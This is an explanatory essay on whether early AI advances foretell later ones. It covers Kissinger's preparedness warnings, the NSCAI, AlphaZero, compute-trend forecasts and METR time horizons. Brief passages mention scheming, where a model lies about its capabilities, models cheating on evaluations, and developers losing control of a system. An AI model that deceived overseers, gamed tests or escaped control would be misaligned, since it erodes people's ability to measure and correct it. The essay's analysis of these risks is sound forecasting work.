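# Do early AI advances foretell later ones? The argument from precursors and the dispute over preparedness

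## What the argument from precursors claims

People who argue from precursors treat an early result in artificial intelligence (AI) as evidence of what later systems will be able to do, and usually warn that institutions are not ready for them. In 2015 a conference speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and soon afterwards a program named AlphaGo beat the world's best players. The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger recalled the talk in his 2018 essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* and concluded that human society was "unprepared" for AI.

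It is a long way from a board game to that conclusion. Four claims cover the distance:

1. The advance claim: an AI system has done something that earlier systems could not do.
2. The path claim: this advance lies on a path to much greater capability, where capability means what a system can do when someone tests it, however few people use it.
3. The impact claim: the greater capability will change society greatly.
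4. The lead-time claim: institutions need longer to respond than they will have.

Someone who doubts the conclusion may accept three of these and reject one, so it helps to know which one is in dispute.

### How each claim can hold while the next fails

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) treats a milestone as an early warning only if other capabilities depend on it. It suggests that experts list the milestones on the way to some event, map which ones depend on which, and watch the few that underpin many others. One of its examples is stochastic gradient descent, a method of training a network through many small corrections, which arguably enabled fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. A program that wins a game with a trick that works only in that game is also a real advance, but it would not count as an early warning because no other capabilities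 depend on it.

"Precursor" can also mean two different things. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) uses the term only for components that a system must have before it can have the full capability. For scheming, roughly an AI system's pursuit of hidden aims, these include reasoning about itself and lying about what it can do. The thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies are instead levels of capability, with no necessary causal link to what comes after. If a component really is indispensable, a system without it cannot yet have the full capability, though a system with it may still lack others. A level gives no such guarantee, so the forecaster has to extrapolate from a measured trend that may not continue.

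*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because further training or better tools may bring out that ability in the same model.

Even if the path claim is right and the greater capability arrives, society may change very little. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes between a capability, its diffusion (its spread into ordinary use), and the harm that follows at a given level of diffusion. A system can be capable but little used because it stays in the laboratory or costs more than the workers it could replace. Good defences can keep the harm low even where diffusion is wide.

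"Change society greatly" is also vague enough to hide a disagreement. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels, all of which involve change that no motivated group could in practice reverse:

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
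- Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human welfare and progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Evidence for the narrow level does not support the radical one, though an argument can shift from one to the other unnoticed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think that wider use of the surveillance technology that already existed when they wrote could irreversibly change policing and state power. Society can therefore change a lot without any advance in capability, so the impact claim does not strictly depend on the path claim.

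Finally, a great change can leave plenty of time if it happens slowly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that when earlier general-purpose technologies automated work, entrepreneurs found new uses for the labour, and that a rapid rise of AI might make this difficult. The lead-time claim depends on the speed of the change, which could differ between the two cases even if the size were the same.

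The argument needs all four claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the advance is certain and that each of the three later claims has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The probability that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which may still be enough to justify preparing.

### The lead-time condition

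Let L be the response time, meaning how long an institution needs to put a working response in place. Let T be the time until the capability arrives. Both run from the same day. The institution is late if

L > T

and it is late by L − T.

Suppose a regulator wants power companies to be able to withstand hacking by AI systems (all numbers here are invented). Getting legal authority takes 12 months, hiring inspectors takes 6, and replacing equipment takes 18. Each step must wait for the one before, so L is 36 months. If the capability arrives in 24 months, a regulator that starts now will finish 12 months late. One that had started a year earlier because of a precursor would have finished just in time. One that waits another year for firmer proof will have only 12 months to do 36 months of work, so it will finish 24 months late.

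Nobody knows T, and its average is a poor guide to whether the regulator will be ready in time. If T is equally likely to be 24 or 60 months, its mean is 42 months, which is more than the 36 the regulator needs, but the regulator still has a 50% chance of being late. The number to estimate is therefore the probability that T is smaller than L.

T also depends on who has to obtain the capability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that a capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. If B is the length of the buffer, the deadline for dealing with widespread misuse is T + B. With a hypothetical buffer of 8 months, the regulator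 that was 12 months late is only 4 months late. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer, slowing the capability's spread and forecasting it clearly at an earlier date. If the danger comes from the most advanced system itself, for example because its developers lose control of it, B is zero and these measures don't help.

Cryptographers have used a similar inequality for years. Large quantum computers will break the public-key encryption now in use, and Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must move to new methods before anyone builds such a machine, and even sooner if their data must stay secret for a long time. Mosca's rule, given in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk* (2017), is to worry if X + Y > Z, where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the time the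 migration takes, and Z is the time until the old encryption can be broken. Y > Z is the same condition as L > T. X is included because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted data today and read it once the machine exists.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that migration takes 5 years, the machine arrives in 12, and secrets must last 10. The migration finishes 7 years before the machine arrives, but data encrypted by the old method just before the switch has to stay secret until year 15, and the machine can read it from year 12. When harm of this kind is possible, the deadline falls well before the capability arrives. An institution can't simply shorten L by hurrying. Mosca warns that a rushed migration is expensive and disruptive and leaves vulnerable systems behind.

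### False alarms and missed alarms

People who watch for precursors can raise a false alarm over a sign that leads nowhere, or miss a large change because it arrives without a sign that anyone recognised. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow for both. They write that nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to more broadly transformative technologies, and that a radical innovation could transform society without a smaller change first to serve as a warning.

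Counting these errors requires stricter definitions. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gives some for a laboratory setting, where a small model gains an ability partway through training. The lead is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm. A miss is an event with no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases with an alarm among those in which the capability never appeared.

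That last definition is a problem for anyone who argues from history, because a list of famous signs that came true includes no cases in which the capability failed to arrive, and so cannot yield a false-alarm rate. It is also hard to establish that a capability will never arrive. Howe distinguishes training runs in which the capability could not form from runs that would have produced it with a larger budget. Outside the laboratory, the two look alike for a long time, so if the capability has not arrived ten years after a sign, the sign may be false or only early.

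A correct alarm can also come too late to be useful, because its lead must be at least as long as L. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this can happen to companies that test their models for precursors of dangerous capabilities. The companies plan to detect the precursor and add safeguards before the danger arrives. But if they test every six months and the danger follows the precursor by four (again, invented figures), both can arrive between one test and the next. The precursor may also never appear, or may appear together with the danger because a single cause produced both, such as a better method of drawing abilities out of a model. More frequent testing helps when the gap is short, but not when there is no gap.

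An institution can always miss fewer important advances by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A ministry that mobilises whenever an AI system sets a new record will miss little but waste a great deal of effort, and after a few false alarms its staff may start to ignore warnings.

### Benchmarks, frontier models and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Barnett and Thiergart explain that if a system correctly answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity benchmark, it should score about the same on further questions from the same set. Real tasks do not come from that set, so how well the score predicts performance on them depends on how well the questions represent them.

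A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so the models that count as frontier change over time. Toner points out that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper. A rule that covers only frontier models will therefore not cover the cheaper models that later acquire a particular dangerous ability.

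The time horizon is meant to measure AI capability in a unit people can picture. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and the times of their successful attempts are used to set each task's length. The AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

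A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people; the model is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the people used as the standard to new hires or freelancers who do not know the project, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less work than a professional who knows the project does in a day.

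### How to score a forecast

Claims about paths and lead times are forecasts, and some people forecast better than others. A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The usual measure goes back to a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no question, its common modern form is

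score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI model will pass a certain benchmark by the end of the year. If one does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles these figures and makes the scale run from 0 to 2.

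Forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they actually believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score for an answer of p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

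A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier worked through ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. The lower score of the real forecasts is evidence of skill.

Brier scoring works less well on rare events, which may include a sudden leap in AI capability. If one forecaster gives such a leap a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025. It would take a great many similar questions to tell which forecaster had the better judgement.

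## Kissinger and the strategists who said society was unprepared

Kissinger's 2018 essay contains only one forecast with a date, that driverless cars would probably be "prevalent on roads within a decade". Most of the essay concerns what self-taught machines might do to human understanding, which is much harder to check. Kissinger kept working on the argument with co-authors until he died in 2023, in two books and several essays. One co-author, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also chaired the commission that told Congress in 2021 that the United States was not prepared for AI.

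### From a Go program to a presidential commission

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger recalled trying to avoid the talk that first made him worry about AI, until Schmidt, at the door, urged him to go back in. The speaker insisted that nobody could have programmed the skill into the machine in advance. Kissinger thought of the Incas, faced with a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He then organised informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, which made him more worried.

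The essay that followed goes back to the printing press. Printing spread knowledge that people could test for themselves, and reason gradually replaced religious doctrine as the main way of explaining the world. Kissinger thought the internet had already begun to weaken this habit, because its users look things up without asking what they mean and political leaders have no time to reflect. AI would go further. Earlier automation found better means to ends that people had set, whereas AI, he wrote, "establishes its own objectives", and it may reach them by a route that people cannot follow. He named three dangers:

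- AI may produce results that nobody intended, because it lacks the context of its instructions. His example was Tay, a chatbot whose developers wanted friendly conversation and got racist and sexist replies.
- AI may change human thinking and values even when it does what people asked. Go players had studied the game partly for what it could teach them about the rest of life, and a program built only to win had changed what the game was for.
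- AI may reach its goals without being able to explain its conclusions. People who rely on such conclusions may lose the ability to make sense of the world they live in.

Then he turned to AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind. It was given only the rules of chess, and by playing against itself it reached within hours a level that, by Kissinger's count, had taken people 1,500 years. He asked where AI would be in five years but did not answer. He thought philosophers knew too little about the technology to help, technologists were busy finding out what was possible, and governments looked mainly at security uses. He proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision, and warned that if the country did not start soon, it would find it had started too late.

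The argument from precursors depends on four claims. The essay covers the advance and the impact in detail, but the other two only briefly. It connects chess to everything else only through the unanswered question about five years. It makes the lead-time claim in one sentence at the end, with no estimate of how long a response would take or how long society had.

### The argument after 2018

In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called AlphaZero, halicin (an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with an AI model) and GPT-3 (an OpenAI program that writes text) "mere first steps". They expected AI to improve at least as fast as computing power, which they estimated would grow a millionfold in 15 to 20 years.

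They also wrote that the largest artificial network of the time had 10,000 times fewer connections than a human brain, and that the gap could close in less than a decade if the number of connections doubled every two years. The arithmetic is wrong. A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 27 years. At the faster pace implied by their millionfold figure, it would take 10 to 13 years. They granted that size does not translate directly into intelligence, so even a correct calculation would not have shown when any particular capability would arrive.

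In February 2023, the same three authors published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal. The essay in effect answered a question Kissinger had asked nearly five years earlier, about where AI would be in five years. Their main worry was the third danger he had described in 2018. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced by steps that anyone could test, but ChatGPT gives answers without sources or reasons, so people may gain knowledge without understanding. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it listed plausible articles, but only one had a real title, and its date was wrong.

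They also guessed that there would be relatively few of the biggest models in the next decade, under highly concentrated control, because they cost more than $1 billion to train. By early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheaper model, Schmidt was warning of "a problem of proliferation" in the interview behind Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). The 2023 essay had acknowledged that older models would become cheaper and power would spread, but only after a transition.

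Kissinger finished the last chapter of *Genesis* a week before his death, according to Losey, in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. His co-authors, Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, published it in 2024. The Aztecs now took the place of the Incas: they had mistaken the Spanish for gods, taken their advice and lost their empire. (Many historians now think the part about gods is a later invention.)

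*Genesis* finally specified the lead time, giving humanity a decade "at most" to get things right, according to Reiss (2025) in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*. The book also proposed more ambitious remedies than before, including an international body to license AI facilities and a joint protocol between the United States and China. Reiss doubted that either could be made to work. If such institutions take longer than ten years to build, they will come too late by the book's own deadline.

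This helps to explain why the book's authors say, in passages that Losey quotes, that some of AI's risks in diplomacy and defence "can be managed successfully only by AI itself", and that it would be best to have AI at work before the new threats arrive. If human institutions are too slow, it is natural to want faster ones. But the AI would already have to be trustworthy, and the authors did not think anyone could take this for granted. According to The Washington Times (2024), they warned that training an AI to understand people and then hoping it respects them is not a safe strategy.

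### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

In August 2018, soon after the essay appeared, Congress set up a 15-member commission to study what AI meant for defence and national security, which was not the job Kissinger had in mind. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the commission's 2021 final report, that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

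They borrowed a dilemma from Kissinger to explain why the government should act before it knew more. Leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and by the time they know enough, they have often lost that freedom. The evidence for the finding itself was more concrete. The government had too few people with technical skills, which Schmidt and Work called its most conspicuous AI deficit. Most of the world's advanced chips came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water, and China was already a peer in many areas of AI.

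NSCAI's *Final Report* set out a long programme. Its main recommendations were these:

- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should be ready to use AI widely by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure, trained staff and faster purchasing. The government should use AI-based defences against AI-based hacking.
- The vice president should lead a new Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House.
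- A Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve should supply technical staff, and immigration rules should attract more of them from abroad.
- Federal spending on AI research outside defence should double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It stood at about $1.5 billion, according to ASU News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of national security*.
- The United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, by paying for factories at home and tightening export controls. Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion for the factories.
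- Washington should affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

The response was quick by the standards of government. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021 that roughly half of the recommendations were in that year's defence bill, though he thought the country was still moving too slowly. In 2022 Congress voted $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. The nuclear commitment took longer, even though it was a statement of principle that needed no new equipment or staff. As Reiss notes, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that a human must always be in the nuclear chain of command, more than three and a half years after the report.

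The commission also used "unprepared" in a different sense from Kissinger. He wanted a society that could understand what AI was doing to it, while the commission wanted a government that could adopt AI faster than its rivals. A country might achieve either goal without the other, and the two can even conflict. More research money may help a government respond sooner, but it may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. If it brings the capabilities forward by more than the response, the country ends up less ready than before.

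### How AlphaZero worked, and what came instead

Kissinger's choice of precursor is easier to judge with the mechanism in view. AlphaZero joined a neural network to a search through possible moves. For any position, the network supplies a probability P for each legal move, which is a guess at how promising it is, and a value between −1 and 1, which is a guess at how the game will end. The search then tries out continuations in simulation. At each step it follows the move with the highest

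Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all the moves together, and c sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 64 tries (the numbers are invented). Move A has a Q of 0.10, a P of 0.5 and 60 tries, so it scores about 0.17. Move B has a Q of 0.05, a P of 0.2 and 4 tries, so it scores 0.37. The search tries B next, although A has looked better up to now, because it has hardly examined B.

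After several hundred tries, AlphaZero plays a move that the search has favoured. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the real result. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network. According to Nye (2021) in *Our AI Odyssey*, AlphaZero could beat Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of this training. In a hundred games it won 28 and drew 72.

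The loop depends on two things that chess supplies for nothing. The rules are exact, so the program can simulate any continuation, and nobody disputes who won. A language model has neither when it learns to write. Developers train it to predict the next word in a huge mass of text that people have written. AlphaZero used no human games at all, and human writing is what a language model is made from. (AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champions, was in between: it studied the games of human experts before it played against itself.)

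OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, the month of the *Atlantic* issue that carried Kissinger's essay. Someone extrapolating from AlphaZero alone would have expected the next big advance to come from machines practising in simulators without human data. Near the end of the five years, the most discussed AI system was ChatGPT, which had learned largely from human writing.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, then became prominent again. ChatGPT's developers had already used it to some extent, with people rating the answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to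 correct answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* described DeepSeek's method in January 2025. DeepSeek trained one model this way without human-written examples of reasoning to copy, and its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. The method resembles AlphaZero's only in part. DeepSeek's researchers tried AlphaZero's kind of search and gave it up, partly because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and their model started as a network trained on trillions of words. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is more like AlphaZero. It applies AlphaZero's algorithm to mathematical proofs in a formal language, where the rules are exact and a computer can check every step.

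By Cremer and Whittlestone's test, AlphaZero was a true precursor if later capabilities depend on it. Reasoning models do depend on training against an automatic score, which AlphaZero had demonstrated, but they depend at least as much on learning from text, which Kissinger's essay never mentions as a route to greater capability. He was right that something much bigger was coming soon, and he identified about half of the reason. His forecast should count for less than one that named the route, because in 2018 he had no argument for why skill at chess would carry over to anything else.

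Driving is a case where early AI advances don't carry over easily. Kissinger and colleagues themselves observed in 2021 that a crowded city street is much harder to simulate than an assembly line. The forecast about driverless cars has until 2028 to come true. Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, still a tiny share of all car journeys. Unless driverless services expand very rapidly, the forecast will fail in most places.

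Kissinger's three warnings have not held up equally well. ChatGPT's invented references are a good example of the first danger, a result that nobody intended. On the second, Kissinger had asked whether people could learn AlphaGo's moves now that a machine had shown them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that they made better and more original decisions after AlphaGo appeared. At least in his own example, the machine seems to have expanded human thinking. The third danger took a form he had not expected. He imagined a driverless car that could give no reason for its choice, but language models give fluent reasons whenever someone asks, though these may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

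### Objections and replies

Kissinger's statement that AI sets its own objectives was easy to criticize. AlphaZero could not choose to lose or to play Go instead, because its programmers had fixed the goal. In Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI*, the computer engineer Eric Holloway pointed out that such programs make decisions using a score that someone else supplies. Nye, a Harvard political scientist, wrote that existing AI has no intention or motivation and so is not equivalent to a human being. He was reviewing a book in which Kissinger had already dropped the claim, and his wording comes almost unchanged from it. According to the book, people specify the objective, and the model that found halicin could not have switched to searching for a cancer drug on its own.

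I think he lost less by this than the critics supposed.

None of the three dangers requires a machine with purposes of its own, and Tay had none. Kissinger and colleagues wrote that a system without motives is still likely to pursue its objectives by unintended means. They also expected people to give machines vaguer goals and ask them how to proceed. A program told to raise a company's profits has to choose hundreds of smaller aims, and those can do harm even if the owner set the final goal.

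Holloway's second argument led him to predict "peak AI". The number of possible sequences doubles with every extra yes-or-no decision, so, he argued, doubling the computing power lets a program look only one decision further ahead. That is true of a program that checks every sequence, but AlphaZero used its network to choose which positions to ignore, and so examined roughly a thousandth as many per second as Stockfish. Another critic in the same article, Jonathan Bartlett, argued that AlphaZero would be worthless wherever it could not simulate the game perfectly. In late 2019 DeepMind's MuZero, which had to learn for itself how the game responds to each move, matched AlphaZero at chess.

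Ridicule of the 2023 essay has also held up poorly. Gizmodo mocked it for fearing a chatbot that could not do elementary arithmetic, but in July 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The complaint about vagueness has held up better. A reviewer for NDU Press (2023) found many of the statements in *The Age of AI* "ambiguous or obvious", and *Book review: Genesis*, posted on the web forum LessWrong, called the later book frustratingly abstract and its descriptions of current AI already out of date. Almost any outcome could fulfil a prediction that AI will alter "the human experience of reality". Nye admired the 2021 book but wished it had covered more fully how people could control AI. The book recommends testing, professional certification and, once again, a national commission, but offers little on how to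 bring these about. Other strategists, including former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, have been more practical.

Another criticism concerns the word "unprepared". *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, accused Kissinger and his 2021 co-authors of treating the advance of AI as inevitable and asking society to adapt to it, when many governments were trying to make AI adapt to society. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had adopted principles for AI in 2019, the G20 had backed similar ones the same year, and UNESCO had endorsed a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. These show that governments were paying more attention to AI than Kissinger gave them credit for in 2018. But principles are an early step towards preparedness, which also requires legal authority and staff, and the reviewer concluded that the national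 inquiry Kissinger had asked for was still to be done.

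## The case that present trends foreshadow much larger advances

Kissinger gave no reason to think that skill at chess would carry over to anything else. Forecasters who extrapolate from trends try to give one. They measure what developers put into AI systems and what those systems can do, and argue that a few more years of growth at the same pace would produce AI that does most of the work people now do at a computer.

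For this to happen, the inputs have to keep growing, the tasks researchers measure have to resemble the tasks that matter, and progress must not stall on some part of the work that AI cannot speed up. By late 2026 there was evidence on all three conditions, some of it from inside the AI companies.

### Counting tenfold gains

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

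Aschenbrenner's method is to count orders of magnitude, or tenfold gains. In the abstract of a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he put the growth in computing power at about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Better algorithms add about the same again, because a method that gets the same result from a third of the computation is worth as much as three times the chips. The two gains multiply, so what he calls effective compute grows by

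3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10 times a year

and by about 10,000 times in four years. In the first essay of the series, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), he allowed for anything between three and six orders of magnitude by 2027, or a thousandfold to a millionfold. On top of this he expected gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A developer can let it use tools, remember earlier work or spend longer on a hard problem, and so turn a chatbot into an agent that carries out whole tasks.

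To turn these numbers into a forecast, Aschenbrenner estimated that OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, those of a smart high-school student. He argued that if four years of growth produced that improvement, another four should produce a similar one, from the high-school student to an expert who can work as a colleague. "If you keep being surprised by AI capabilities, just start counting the OOMs," he advised, meaning orders of magnitude.

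The comparison to a child is the weak point because school years don't measure AI capability. GPT-4 knew more law than any teenager and still failed at puzzles that a child could solve. One earlier jump is also little evidence of how much ability the next ten-thousandfold increase will produce. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas linking a model's prediction error to the resources used in training, don't settle that question either, because a lower error is not the same as the ability to do a job. Two months after the essays came out, Kannegieter (2024) complained in *AI Timelines and National Security* that they built their claims on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

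Still, unlike Kissinger, Aschenbrenner described how larger advances might come about. One of the unhobbling gains he listed was giving models more computation while they answer, and three months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which used this method. He also warned that developers might run out of text to train on, which was the main threat to his forecast. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since eased that shortage in mathematics and programming, because a model can produce its own practice material. It helps much less in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

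### From better coding to faster research

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, adds a feedback loop to present trends. In the scenario, an imaginary company called OpenBrain trains its models above all to write code and do AI research, so it can use them to build the next models.

The scenario expresses the effect as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The company reaches 1.5 in early 2026. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than its best engineers, but the multiplier rises only to 4, which may seem surprisingly low for such a workforce.

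It is low because coding is only part of research. Let s be the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, and k the factor by which it speeds up the rest. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If s is a quarter (an invented figure) and k is 10, research goes about 3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research could go at most 4 times as fast. To exceed that limit, the AI must also take over the remaining share, which includes deciding which experiments are worth running. In the scenario, it does so during 2027, and by September the multiplier is about 50, limited mainly by computing power for experiments.

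The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. By Aschenbrenner's figures, chips account for the other half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 4 would make AI as a whole improve (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 times as fast. The loop therefore starts modestly. How far it goes depends mostly on s, and there was almost no evidence about s in 2025.

### How fast time horizons have grown

The AI 2027 team later called METR's time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an article critical of how people use the chart. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. The curve that METR fits to a model's results has the form

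p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. Suppose h is one hour and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A manager who needs an 80% success rate could trust this model only with tasks a quarter as long as its headline horizon. METR runs each model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating.

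In March 2025 the longest horizon, that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about one hour, and METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. November 2026 was 20 months later, so the trend implied

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year.

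The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks. The November figure comes from a new, harder set, and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours on the previous set unreliable. An earlier change also made a large difference. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged METR's set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

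The forecast also depends heavily on where the trend line starts. The doubling times in this table all come from METR, and each row projects forward from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | about 7 months | 7 hours |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 25 hours |
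| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 117 hours |

The third row comes very close to 27 hours, but nobody could have known in March 2025 to use it. Every row after the first also includes models released after that date, so part of their accuracy is hindsight. Even a forecaster who trusted the trend completely would have had to choose between 7 and 117 hours.

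In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate led Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, to raise her forecast to more than 100 hours. Her January forecast now looks much better than the revised one, because the horizon measured in November was 27 hours, though on harder tasks.

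METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested.

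The same proportional increase in time horizon may also take more improvement at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Models could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes on METR's revised estimate, so some of the rapid growth between 2023 and early 2025 was easier than it looked. This doesn't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

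For an institution with a fixed response time, the change in pace matters more than the exact horizon. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, which is about 18 months at the old pace and 9 or 10 at the new one. A regulator that needed a year to respond would be ready in time at the old pace but not at the new one.

### Money and computing power

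Developers can buy more computing power only while someone pays for it. Todd (2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year and was a growing share of the total.

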